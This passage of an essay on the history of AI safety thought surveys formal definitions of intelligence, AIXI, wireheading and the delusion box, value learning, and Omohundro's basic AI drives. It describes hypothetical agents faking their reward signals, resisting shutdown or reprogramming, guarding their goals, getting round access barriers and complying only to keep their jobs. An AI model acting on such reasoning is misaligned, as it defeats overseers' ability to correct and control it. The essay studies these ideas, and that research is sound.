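The formula ranks some simple cases sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is only one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many. A crude learning program scores higher. It keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, so it can learn at least something in almost any environment.

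Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every case. The score also depends a little on the programming language used to measure K, so changing the language can change which of two agents ranks higher. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the definition into a practical test. They thought that without a more precise definition of general intelligence, people trying to build it could not reliably measure their progress.

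### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier, gets the highest possible score on the measure, which grew out of that work. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed so far, giving more weight to simpler ones. It then calculates the total reward it could expect after each possible action, assuming it keeps choosing as well as it can, and takes the action with the highest total. The next observation rules out some of the environments, and AIXI repeats the calculation with the rest.

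No computer could run AIXI, even in principle, but mathematicians can still prove theorems about it. Hutter showed that its performance approaches the best possible in any environment where a general agent could do the same. Legg and Hutter suggest that AIXI might be considered the perfect artificial intelligence, at least in theory. Pei Wang, who thinks intelligence means coping with limited knowledge and resources, denies that AIXI is intelligent at all.

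### Who decides what counts as success

Legg and Hutter illustrate their model with the Two Coins Game. In each round the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. A correct guess wins both coins, and a wrong one wins nothing. With fair coins, a player who always guesses one head wins half the rounds, the best possible result. If the coins are biased, a good player notices and changes its guess.

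If the environment rewards wrong guesses instead, the player sees the same coin tosses, but the best strategy is different.

| Guess | Chance of winning if correct guesses pay | Chance of winning if wrong guesses pay |
|---|---|---|
| Zero heads | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| One head | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two heads | 1/4 | 3/4 |

A player that learns from its rewards will settle on one head in the original game, and on zero or two heads in the reversed game. It does well in both, and both results add to its universal intelligence. The two games also have almost the same weight, because a program for the reversed game is just a program for the original with one more instruction to swap the payoffs. (To belong in E, either game would have to make its payments smaller over time, so that the total stays below 1.)

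The same construction works outside coin games. One environment might reward a hospital robot whenever a patient recovers, and another, hardly more complicated, might reward it whenever a patient dies. An agent with a very high score would learn to do well in either environment, and the measure takes no account of which one people would want.

Legg and Hutter point out that the agent's goal is fixed in a narrow sense and flexible in a broad one. A dog in training may only ever want treats, but its trainer can use treats to teach it almost any trick. This differs subtly from the definitions Legg and Hutter began with, such as Sternberg's, in which people pursue whatever they themselves want. In the equation, every agent is supposed to maximize reward, and only what the environment rewards varies. Stuart Russell later called this kind of arrangement, in which a machine pursues an objective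 that comes from outside, the standard model of AI.

The weighting by simplicity favours goals that are simpler to specify, whether or not they are better. A program needs very few instructions to reward an agent for keeping a light on. To reward it for making people's lives go well, a program would have to describe people and what they care about. If this took 100 more bits, the environment's weight would be smaller by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>, or more than 10<sup>30</sup>. An agent could therefore be useless at what people care about most and lose almost nothing from its score. Such an agent might be unlikely in practice, since anything that learns well in most simple environments can probably learn in many complicated ones too. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the weighting on other grounds. It supports judging intelligence by decisions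 across a wide range of environments, but not using Occam's razor to decide how much each one counts.

### Inability and indifference

While setting up their model, Legg and Hutter briefly consider an agent that has no goal, or no desire to apply its intelligence to the world around it. They allow that it might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but set it aside because its intelligence would be "unobservable and, more importantly, of no practical consequence".

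This is reasonable for an agent that never does anything, but less reasonable for one that wants something other than the reward. Suppose two players of the Two Coins Game both guess at random, so each wins a third of the rounds. One can't work out the odds. The other could, but has no interest in coins. If someone offered it a prize it wanted, it would start guessing one head every time. Until then, the two players have the same score, because the measure can't distinguish inability from indifference. The second player's intelligence could have major practical consequences once the player found a use for it.

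An agent that tries to fail scores even lower than one that acts at random. A player that always guesses zero heads in the original game wins only a quarter of the rounds, fewer than it would win by chance. An agent that earned as little as possible in every environment would have the lowest score of all, even though it would have to understand those environments as well as AIXI does. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this exception when they call an agent that acts at random the least intelligent, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly".

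People who test animals face a similar problem. Legg and Hutter warn that researchers may design tests around human senses, movements and motives, and note that an animal has to learn what a task is before it can show its ability to do it. An experimenter can count on a hungry rat to want food, but Legg and Hutter have to stipulate that a machine seeks reward.

A high score doesn't show that an agent wants reward as a final goal, either. Clinger, which passed every vocational exam to keep its job, could also get a high score. Total reward can't exceed 1 in any environment, so the amount left to earn shrinks over time. An agent could do exactly what AIXI would do for a very long time, then turn to a goal of its own and lose very little of its score. By waiting long enough, it could make the loss as small as it liked.

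In 2007, Legg and Hutter listed twelve properties of a good test or definition of intelligence, including that it should be valid, general, objective, free of bias towards any species, and practical to use. None of the twelve concerns the system's goals. They also answered criticisms they had met when presenting the work at conferences. Some people had told them the definition was obviously wrong, and others had asked about consciousness or about machines that merely look up their answers in an enormous table. None of the criticisms they answered was about whether a machine with a very high score would be safe. They described such a machine as an impressive piece of technology with many potential uses.

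Legg and Hutter came closest to the problem when they answered a possible objection that the real universe doesn't provide rewards. They agreed that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, which in people happens inside the person. But they didn't want to give the agent control over that interpretation, because a perfect agent would give itself the maximum reward forever, much as a person might take drugs, and the measure would become meaningless. They thought a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that monitors the world and rewards the agent. For their purposes, though, it was enough to treat that system as part of the environment and assume the agent couldn't interfere with it.

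### What happens when the agent can reach its reward

Four years later, Ring and Orseau dropped that assumption in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a paper presented at the AGI-11 conference. They modelled their agents on AIXI but gave them a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. The box stands for any shortcut a clever machine might find in the real world, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its rewards.

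Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued that an agent seeking reward would use the box to set its reward to 1 on every turn. They calculated that if the agent can expect an average reward of *r* without the box, it will start using the box, at the latest, once its probability that the box exists passes 1/(2 − *r*). A higher *r* therefore delays the switch but doesn't prevent it. A player of the original Two Coins Game averages one half, so it would give up guessing by the time it was about 67% sure the box exists. In the reversed game, where honest play averages three quarters, the threshold is 80%.

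They also considered three other kinds of agent. The first has a goal that its designer defined in terms of its observations, and it uses the box to show itself observations that meet the goal. The second tries to predict what it will observe next, so it uses the box to feed itself predictable observations. Only the third, which seeks knowledge, mostly leaves the box alone, because it can't learn anything new about the world from a signal it wrote itself.

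Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program, so that the agent could in effect die. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box already receives the maximum reward, and can lose it only if something changes its program. They analysed a simplified case in which the agent's program could change only into a "simpleton" that always sets the reward to 0. They argued that the best reward-seeking agent would then behave exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its own code. It resembles a drug user but is more capable, because it can still see what is going on around it. It would have a reason to stop anyone from reprogramming it, including a designer who had noticed how it was using the box.

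These arguments concern idealised agents, and Ring and Orseau call most of them "arguments" rather than proofs. They also depend on how the agent's goal is defined. If the goal is a high reward signal, the agent can achieve it by faking the signal, whereas an agent that wanted the coins themselves would gain nothing by faking the payment. This is the clearest case so far of an argument about risk that depends on how intelligent agents are defined.

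According to the reference article *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to take control of its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. Ring and Orseau's paper and its companion won that year's Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize. Later writers at MIRI treated the delusion box as part of a broader difficulty. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses AIXI as the model for an agent that stands outside its environment, and contrasts it with an agent that is made of the same material as its environment and so faces threats from inside itself.

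In *Learning what to value*, a paper from the same conference, Daniel Dewey (2011) objected to reward as a goal more generally. He argued that a reward-seeking machine in the real world pursues only reward, which isn't what people want, so its goals and theirs will often conflict. Such a machine might rearrange its surroundings to get rewards without achieving anything its designers intended. He proposed *value learners* as an alternative. A value learner tries to maximise a utility function, a rule that scores how good each possible outcome is, but it doesn't know at first which utility function is the right one. Its designers tell it what counts as evidence, and it learns the rest. *Superintelligence 21*, a later discussion guide, compares it to someone who wants to help a friend but has to find out along the way what she needs.

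Under Dewey's proposal, designers don't have to write down everything people value, but they still have to specify what counts as evidence of those values, and a mistake there could be just as serious. If the evidence is how often people smile, for example, the machine could learn that people value smiling.

### Goals about the world

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin-Madison submitted a reply within weeks of the conference. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, accepted that agents shouldn't judge success by their observations, and proposed that they judge it by their model of the world. He used his dogs as an example. As he wrote, he couldn't see or hear them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Their happiness was one of his motives, so he had a reason to avoid any delusion about how they were.

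An agent of this kind first learns a model of its environment from experience. It then uses the model to calculate how good things are, including in parts of the world it can't observe directly. When it isn't sure what state the world is in, it averages over the possible states, weighted by their likelihood.

Hibbard tested this on a very small example. The agent scores 1 whenever it matches a hidden true-or-false variable and 0 otherwise. Guessing at random would score a half on average. The variable follows a pattern that breaks at random about 1% of the time, so to do better the agent has to keep watching for breaks. The agent could also switch on a delusion box and choose its own observations. But it can predict that this would make its guesses less accurate and lower its score, so it leaves the box off. If the pattern never broke, an agent that had learned it would no longer need to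 watch, and would lose this reason to avoid the box.

The approach has other limits, most of which Hibbard states himself. He gives two worked examples but no general proof. The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has learned anything, then rely on the agent to match the description to something in its model. If the goal is "John Smith is healthy", for example, the agent has to work out who John Smith is and what health means for him. Hibbard thought this was feasible for agents in the physical world, though not in arbitrary environments. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he concedes that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent with a bad one has simpler problems. For example, a person might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot himself.

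Hutter later worked on the problem with Tom Everitt in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The term "wireheading" comes from experiments in which rats stopped eating in order to activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains. Everitt and Hutter agree that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the state of the world inside its model. But they identify a separate danger, that an agent still learning what to value might tamper with the evidence so that it points to a goal that is easier to satisfy. In the example of the friend, this would be like persuading her that all she needs is a cup of tea.

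Reward seemed like a convenient way to leave the goal open. Once researchers asked what a reward-seeking agent would do in the real world, they had to think about what its goal should refer to, how it would learn the goal and whether it could interfere with the learning. AIXI gave them an exact agent to reason about, so they could study these questions mathematically before anyone had built an AGI. This supports the idea that AI safety could be a research programme of its own, but it doesn't show that the results would carry over to the machines engineers eventually built.

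### Hibbard and Muehlhauser on learning human values

Hibbard had done technical work on safety, but he wasn't mainly worried about the technical problem. He discussed this with Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, between April and July 2012. They agreed at the start that AGI was likely within the century, that it posed existential and other serious risks, and that making it go well would take careful effort.

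Muehlhauser wanted to speed up research on safety and slow down research on capability. Hibbard supported speeding up safety research but thought slowing down capability research was impossible, because businesses, armies and politicians all had strong reasons to want more capable AI. He was also more afraid that a machine would understand its owners' values perfectly and help them dominate everyone else than that it would fail to understand human values.

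Hibbard reasoned that people are part of the world, so an agent like AIXI that learns an accurate model of the world also learns what people value. He thought any machine clever enough to threaten humanity would be clever enough to learn those values. Muehlhauser replied that "capability does not imply motivation". A superintelligent machine could learn what people value and still not care, and he thought billions of possible goals would lead to human extinction. He compared getting the first such machine to pursue human values to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

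Hibbard wasn't denying this logical separation. He expected designers to turn the values a machine had learned into its utility function. He admitted that people's preferences are inconsistent, change over time and conflict with other people's. But he thought an adequate solution would rule out extinction, since every reasonable person considers it about the worst thing that could happen.

Muehlhauser thought even this was unsafe. Some people believe there are fates worse than death, and a few philosophers think it would be better if nobody existed. A designer would also have to specify what counts as a human, which gets difficult if people enhance their brains or copy them into computers. Hibbard changed "maximally" negative to "nearly maximal" but otherwise kept his view. He conceded he had no proof of a solution, and attributed their different levels of worry to "different intuitions".

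Muehlhauser and Hibbard also disagreed about reinforcement learning. Muehlhauser said that nobody could build a Friendly AI out of a reward-seeking agent. This puzzled Hibbard, because AIXI is a reward-seeking agent and a paper from the institute had presented it as an important milestone. Muehlhauser answered that AIXI was an important advance in AI but couldn't take on goals that were good for people. A footnote in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, which he wrote with Louie Helm, goes further. It sets reward-seeking agents aside because they might hijack their own rewards and might never become superintelligent, since they don't model themselves and so can't protect or improve their own hardware. AIXI, which scored highest on the best-known formal definition of intelligence, was therefore not the kind of machine the institute feared most.

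Both men distinguished a machine's abilities from its goals and wanted more work on safety. They disagreed about how hard it would be to specify good goals, and about whether people who could do it would choose goals that served everyone, but their conclusions did not depend on different definitions of intelligence.

### Legg and Hutter on risk

Legg had been thinking about the danger for years, though the 2007 paper barely mentions it. At the end of his doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), he wrote that a superintelligent machine would come about as close to absolute power as anything could, because by his definition it could achieve a very wide range of goals. Such a machine would be powerful whichever goal it had, so it matters a great deal which one it gets. Legg hoped that careful preparation could prevent a disaster and perhaps bring about great prosperity.

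In 2011 Alexander Kruel put the same questions to Legg and other experts. Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He put the chance of human extinction from badly done AI within about a year of human-level AI at maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He still ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He wanted much more money to go into reducing the risk, but thought the main obstacle was cultural, because few researchers took seriously the idea of human-level AI in their lifetimes.

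Other remarks by Legg suggest that he felt isolated. In an online comment, he wrote that most AI researchers he talked to about AGI safety thought it was "nuts", including some who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. He told TIME that he used to bring up AGI and its risks to see how people reacted, because many of them found that sort of thing "completely bonkers". A definition that left out goals could hardly have reassured these researchers, since Legg had helped to write one and was more worried than they were.

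Hutter's "Can Intelligence Explode?" (2012) responded to an article by the philosopher David Chalmers. Hutter distinguished machines that think faster from machines that think better, and considered what an explosion in either would mean for the diversity and value of life. He also asked whether intelligence has a limit. On his and Legg's measure it does, because no agent can score higher than AIXI, but this is little reassurance because AIXI would be far more capable than any human.

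Legg disagreed with the Singularity Institute about how to respond to the danger. When Kruel asked him whether work on provable friendliness should come first, Legg called it a chicken-and-egg problem, because researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work. He thought they could usefully consider some theoretical issues, but that an abstract analysis would be very shaky without a concrete understanding of the machine. In his online comment he argued for making the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, because provably safe designs that existed only in theory wouldn't help if another machine had already killed everyone. He preferred a machine that would "only probably" kill people to one that almost certainly would, built by people who had never thought about safety.

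MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* adopts Legg's one-sentence definition of intelligence, though it calls the definition "a bit vague". Legg and MIRI also agreed that intelligence could be extremely dangerous, but Legg co-founded DeepMind to build AGI, while MIRI set out to develop the kind of abstract theory he expected to be shaky.

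## The Singularity Institute: intelligence as optimization

In the late 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted someone to build a superintelligent machine as soon as possible, by any method that might work. He expected the machine to work out what was right better than people could. By the end of 2002 he thought the design he had favoured would have killed everyone. He described this change of mind in a series of blog posts in September 2008, which give some idea of whether a new definition of intelligence caused it.

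### From moral machines to a fallback plan

*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs Yudkowsky's 1997 argument that nobody has a good reason to avoid building a superintelligence. If life has no meaning, no outcome is better than any other, so building one is no worse than doing anything else. If life does have a meaning, philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years, so people need a superintelligence to find it for them.

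The argument assumes that a machine that discovered what was right would do it. Yudkowsky later realized that he had thought of "should" as a force that binds any mind that works it out. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, he adds that he had avoided thinking too hard about where the machine would get its method for discovering morality if its programmers couldn't supply one.

These assumptions about motivation did not rest on a definition of intelligence. In *My Best and Worst Mistake*, Yudkowsky recalls that he had deliberately refused to define intelligence. He had seen AI researchers define it as something easy, such as logical reasoning, then write a simple program that did it and announce that they had created intelligence. His own rough idea of what he was looking for was "something powerful enough to take stars apart for raw material". That idea already left out goals, yet he still expected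 superintelligence to be good.

Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000. He recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. One of them was presumably Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, and Yudkowsky thought it would be wrong to take his money for a project that ignored this preference. He therefore began looking for a fallback in case superintelligent machines didn't derive their motives from pure logic. For the first time, he had to think about how a programmer would put a morality into a machine, though he still thought his plan was sound and needed only a small fix.

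### *Creating Friendly AI*

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which is nearly the length of a book, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that the field of AI aims to understand intelligence and create a mind at least equal to a human one. He then raised "another question", whether that mind will benefit the world, and answered it with a design for the machine's goals. Ben Goertzel, who later disagreed with the institute about safety, called the work the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

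Yudkowsky thought an AI advanced enough to make real-world plans might quickly improve far beyond the human level. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI being stupid or misinformed and, to be cautious, assumed that nobody could restrain it by force. Safety then had to depend on the AI's goals.

Yudkowsky imagined a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters favour the right and the Sinisters the left, but both ultimately want fewer accidents. A programmer could write "drive on the right" into an AI that controls the traffic, but that would be a mistake if the left were safer. A perfectly Friendly controller would aim to minimise accidents and choose the side that did so. Yudkowsky hoped for an AI that would act well even if one of its programmers was wrong about what was Friendly, and ideally even if all of them were. In his design,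 the AI treats its current description of Friendliness as an approximation, and what its programmers tell it as evidence about what they were trying to describe. It can then correct a goal much as it would correct a mistaken belief. Ten years later, Daniel Dewey's value learners relied on a similar idea.

A sceptic might object that an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a then-unsolved mathematical problem, could kill everyone by turning the whole solar system into computers. Yudkowsky replied that everyone who hears this story recognizes the behaviour as unfriendly, so people must have some way of judging what is unfriendly. If a machine could fully understand how people make that judgement, designers might not need to compromise.

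At this stage he recommended Friendly AI as a precaution. He didn't know whether a superintelligence that turned everything into paperclips was possible, and he still planned to start writing code as soon as the institute could afford it. He had begun a separate research programme on goals before he was sure that goals were logically independent of intelligence.

### A process with no mind in it

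According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a science fiction story he was trying to write made him sure. The story involved a mindless physical effect that forces a chosen event to happen, along with whatever must happen first. If the chosen event is a letter reaching Paris on Friday, someone has to post it in time, and before that someone has to buy a stamp.

Yudkowsky had been thinking of human intelligence and natural selection as opposites, since people plan ahead and evolution doesn't. The effect in his story was a third thing that reliably produced improbable results, and he concluded that each of the three "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He called anything that does this an *optimization process*. An AI of this kind has a model that links possible actions to possible outcomes, and a utility function that scores the outcomes. Someone could replace the utility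 function and get a machine that steered the future toward different outcomes just as effectively.

Yudkowsky then concluded that his 1997 design would have converted everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run, and wiped out humanity in the process. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates this realization to late 2002. After that, he thought nobody should proceed with an AI design without knowing that it was safe, and he stopped planning to write code.

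By Yudkowsky's own account, a new concept of intelligence affected what he thought people should do. He didn't think the usual definition, which describes intelligence as achieving goals, would have done the same. He observed that people who use that definition can still imagine a machine that wisely judges between goals, or realizes that its programmers meant something different. It is harder to imagine a physical effect that delivers letters doing either. Both definitions leave the goals open, but he thought the danger was obvious only under the one that doesn't refer to a mind.

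He wrote this account about six years later and admitted that he wasn't sure of the order of events or even the year. One reader remembered most of it happening about a year earlier. He was also presenting optimization as his definition of intelligence that same month, so he may have overstated its role. But the change of vocabulary predates his 2008 account. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) apologised for still writing "Artificial Intelligence" when "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate.

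### Measuring optimization power

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky explained how to quantify the idea. His example was a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. Almost no other arrangement of those atoms would be a car, so whoever designed it hit a tiny target in an enormous space of possibilities.

To measure this, an observer lists every possible outcome and ranks them by the system's own preferences. The observer then counts how many are at least as good as the one the system actually reached. The smaller this share of the total, the more powerful the system. Yudkowsky expressed the result in bits, using a logarithm to base 2:

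$$\text{optimization power} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the actual one}}$$

Suppose a greenhouse has ten heaters, each either on or off. This gives 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible settings. On a frosty night the gardener wants as many heaters on as possible. If she gets all ten on, that is the best of the 1,024 settings, which is 10 bits. If she gets nine on, eleven settings are at least as good (the ten with nine heaters on, and the one with all ten), which is about 6.5 bits. A one-in-a-million outcome is about 20 bits.

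Now suppose a saboteur, who wants as few heaters on as possible, has control of the switches instead.

| Heaters on | Gardener's optimization power | Saboteur's optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| 9 | 6.5 bits | almost 0 bits |
| 5 | 0.7 bits | 0.7 bits |
| 1 | almost 0 bits | 6.5 bits |
| 0 | 0 bits | 10 bits |

Calculating any of these numbers requires knowing what the person at the switches prefers, but the formula works equally well for any preferences. A saboteur who freezes every plant counts as exactly as powerful as a gardener who saves them all. Yudkowsky himself concluded that powerful optimization processes can have different preferences, and that some possible minds would steer the future into regions that are not good.

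An agent that deliberately loses gets the lowest score on Legg and Hutter's measure, but it would get a high score on Yudkowsky's because it is getting what it wants. To use Yudkowsky's measure, though, an observer first has to find out what the agent wants. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky asks how anyone could know that a random-looking series of 30 coin tosses wasn't exactly what some mind intended. He suggests crediting a system with preferences only when this helps predict what it will do. For example, a person playing chess against Deep Blue can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. This test would not have exposed Clinger during its exams, since a wish to help and a wish to keep the job predicted the same answers.

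One reader pointed out that climbing the only hill in a landscape is easier than finding the highest of many peaks, even if the targets are the same size. Yudkowsky agreed that his number doesn't measure effort. The economist Robin Hanson asked how intelligence differed from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely things.

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He measured efficiency as optimization power divided by the resources used. Evolution produced butterflies, which no engineer can build, but it needed millions of species and vast stretches of time, so he called it stupid by human standards. "Cross-domain" excludes systems like Deep Blue, which can optimize only chess positions. People can work across domains, for example by digging miles underground for geothermal energy to light their homes, which uses parts of nature that candle-makers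 knew nothing about.

The institute went on using this definition for years. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* adopts it while admitting that it is imprecise, and suggests that a better version would average over a standard set of preferences and environments, giving more weight to those people care about, such as doing science rather than painting abstract art. This version would still measure how well a machine could satisfy various preferences, but not which preferences it had.

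Yudkowsky also had a practical reason for the definition. He thought the concept of a powerful optimization process was all anyone needed to discuss an AI that could help or harm humanity on a global scale. If a machine wiped out humanity, he argued, it would be no comfort that it was merely mechanical and "not really intelligent". The concept had strengthened his worry about AI in 2002, and by 2008 he preferred it partly because it was useful for discussing the danger he already believed in.

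### The golem genie

Two chapters in a 2012 book, *Singularity Hypotheses*, developed the institute's case for academic readers. In "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", Luke Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon defined intelligence as an agent's capacity for efficient cross-domain optimization of the world according to its own preferences. They used "AI" to mean systems that match or exceed human intelligence in virtually every domain of interest. Neither definition restricts what an agent's preferences can be.

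In the other chapter, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Louie Helm recommended avoiding the word "intelligence" for such machines. Psychologists have found that ordinary people associate intelligence with being careful, creative and socially competent, and think intelligent people are less likely to be dishonest or unreliable. Muehlhauser and Helm suspected that people like intelligence and so assume it comes with other things they like. Even experts make this assumption. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had suggested that machines might be more moral than people, partly because people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. Whatever explains that pattern in people, such as their brains or social circumstances, may be absent in a machine.

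They proposed the term "machine superoptimizer" instead. They wrote that if such a machine aims to maximise the number of paperclips, its ability gives no reason to expect that it will be honest while making them, decide that it has made enough, or be talked out of its goal by a moral argument.

Muehlhauser and Helm used a thought experiment to show how hard it would be to choose the goal. An unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years to collect a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe forever. If nobody has written a complete set by then, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone tells it. They called it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories follows orders literally, for example by polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

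The obvious candidates turn out badly. If the genie has to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the same moment of bliss. If it has to minimise suffering, it could painlessly kill everyone. If it has to satisfy people's desires, those desires will conflict, and the genie might find it easier to rewire people's brains so that they only want to lie quietly on the ground. Strict rules can also conflict, or fail to cover a situation. A machine that must never harm a human has no permitted option if every action, including doing nothing, harms somebody.

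Muehlhauser and Helm attributed these results to two properties of the genie. Its "superpower" lets it find extreme methods that people would never expect, and its "literalness" makes it follow the principles exactly and ignore common sense. They thought a machine superoptimizer would have both. They didn't believe that more than two thousand years of moral philosophy had produced a theory that was safe to give such a machine. They saw more promise in theories based on what people would want under ideal conditions.

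### From the definition to safety first

Muehlhauser and Helm, citing Muehlhauser and Salamon, wrote that the only lasting solution may be to make an AI want what people want before it improves itself beyond their control. Muehlhauser and Salamon recommended that safety research outpace capability research, so that people can build a safe superhuman AI before anyone builds an arbitrary one. The definition of intelligence alone cannot justify this separate research programme.

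The optimization definition answers people who infer good character from the word "intelligence", but it doesn't show that anyone could build a very intelligent machine with terrible preferences. Similarly, a definition of "horse" that doesn't mention colour allows for green horses without showing that any exist. In 1997, Yudkowsky could have accepted the optimization definition and still insisted that any mind so capable would discover what was right and be motivated to do it. Answering him requires an argument about how minds get their motives, which Nick Bostrom later tried to supply with the orthogonality thesis.

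Real AI might also fit the definition badly. Commenting on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a reader called Roko objected that some minds, including his own, are not optimization processes of the kind Yudkowsky described. He added that people should not necessarily build a kind of agent just because it is mathematically simple. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't regard humans as maximizers of expected utility either, but he stood by the general insight. If AGI turned out to be as inconsistent as people are, a theory of perfectly consistent optimizers might do little to make it safe.

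The institute knew its argument needed further premises. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued separately that an AI might use up resources people need to survive, that it might improve suddenly, and that human values are extremely complicated. They thought the first AI that could do AI research as well as people might become superintelligent before researchers and policymakers could develop adequate safeguards. Cheap hardware might already be plentiful by the time somebody wrote the software. They admitted that the speed of improvement was hard to estimate, because later improvements might be harder than early ones.

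A definition of intelligence can't determine how fast a machine will become more intelligent. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this speed at length in late 2008 and debated it again in 2011. Whether safety has to come first depends heavily on it. If AI improves slowly, people may have time to notice bad goals in weaker machines and correct them. No one has this chance with the Golem Genie, which is already unstoppable when it first appears.

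The argument also assumes that values are hard to specify. Superpower is just a great deal of optimization power, but literalness depends on how people give the machine its goal. Bill Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and Yudkowsky worried that such a machine might meet its goal by making tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Magical Categories*, he quotes Hibbard's reply that a machine better than people at reading expressions would certainly not be fooled. Hibbard was surely right about what the machine could recognize but, as Muehlhauser later told him, a machine can know what people value without being motivated by it. Whether training would give it a goal that the tiny pictures satisfied is an engineering question. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues themselves suggested that an AI might learn human values by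 observing people and asking them questions, so nobody would need to write out a complete list of principles.

Even if AI improves quickly and values are hard to specify, it might be too early for useful research. Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that learning how to reduce the risks would become easier as advanced AI got closer. They still wanted to start early on work whose benefits would accumulate, such as designing systems that can rewrite themselves without changing their goals. They compared such a system to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill he knew would make him want to kill people.

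Yudkowsky compared building an AGI to walking over ground that might hide a landmine, and refused to take a step until he knew it was safe. In a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg predicted that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. He preferred making the first AGI as safe as possible to waiting for a proof. Another reader replied that there was no point in building AGI sooner without knowing that the outcome would be good.

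## Omohundro and Bostrom on the relation between intelligence and goals

A machine can meet the optimization definition and have terrible goals. Few engineers would choose such goals on purpose, but the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that good intentions offer little protection, because a machine with a harmless goal can also be dangerous. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) described several "drives" that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro presented the paper in March 2008 at the first AGI conference, to people who were trying to build such systems, and it appeared in the proceedings.

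According to the transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro began by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. "I don't care what the goal is," he added, and it didn't matter to him whether the system used neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. An earlier speaker on military robots had joked that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro told the audience that even a chess robot could do harm.

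### How a chess robot becomes dangerous

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gives the robot the goal of winning as many games as possible against good players. Suppose it wins 20 games a day and values future wins as much as present ones.

Suppose a robot's only goal is to win games, and its owner plans to unplug it tonight. If it could prevent this for a year, it would win 7,300 more games. Even a 1% chance of success would gain it 73 games on average, while cooperating would gain it none. The robot therefore has a reason to resist, although it has no fear of death and nobody programmed it to survive. If the owner seems likely to keep trying, it also has a reason to kill the owner, and Omohundro pointed out that nothing in its goal counts against murder.

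Suppose the owner instead wants to reprogram the robot to spend half its time on draughts. Afterwards the robot would be content with ten chess wins a day, but it judges the change by its current goal, and by that standard ten wins are worse than twenty. It therefore has a reason to protect its goal from anyone who might change it.

Self-improvement is attractive for a similar reason. If a better search method would let the robot win two more games a day, it would have a reason to spend a week offline installing it. It would miss 140 wins that week, make them up in 70 days, and come out ahead after that. It would have to ensure that rewriting its software didn't accidentally change its goal, so it would also have a reason to study its own design and state its goal explicitly.

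More computing power would let the robot look further ahead, and money would let it buy chess books and hire tutors. It could earn the money honestly, but its only reason not to rob a bank would be the risk of getting caught and playing less chess. It would also try to use its resources more efficiently, which is the least worrying of the drives.

Omohundro doubted that engineers could simply forbid any of this. If they blocked the robot's access to its own code, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second machine without one. He recommended giving AI systems cooperative goals and developing laws and ways to enforce them.

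The drives depend on the goal. A robot that only wanted to win today's game would have no reason to stop its owner from unplugging it tonight. If its goal were instead to do what its owner wanted, resisting would usually defeat that goal. Omohundro also listed unusual cases in which a system would change its own goal. It might adopt a real desire for revenge, and let others see it, to deter them from attacking. A system facing destruction might also accept a modified goal to survive.

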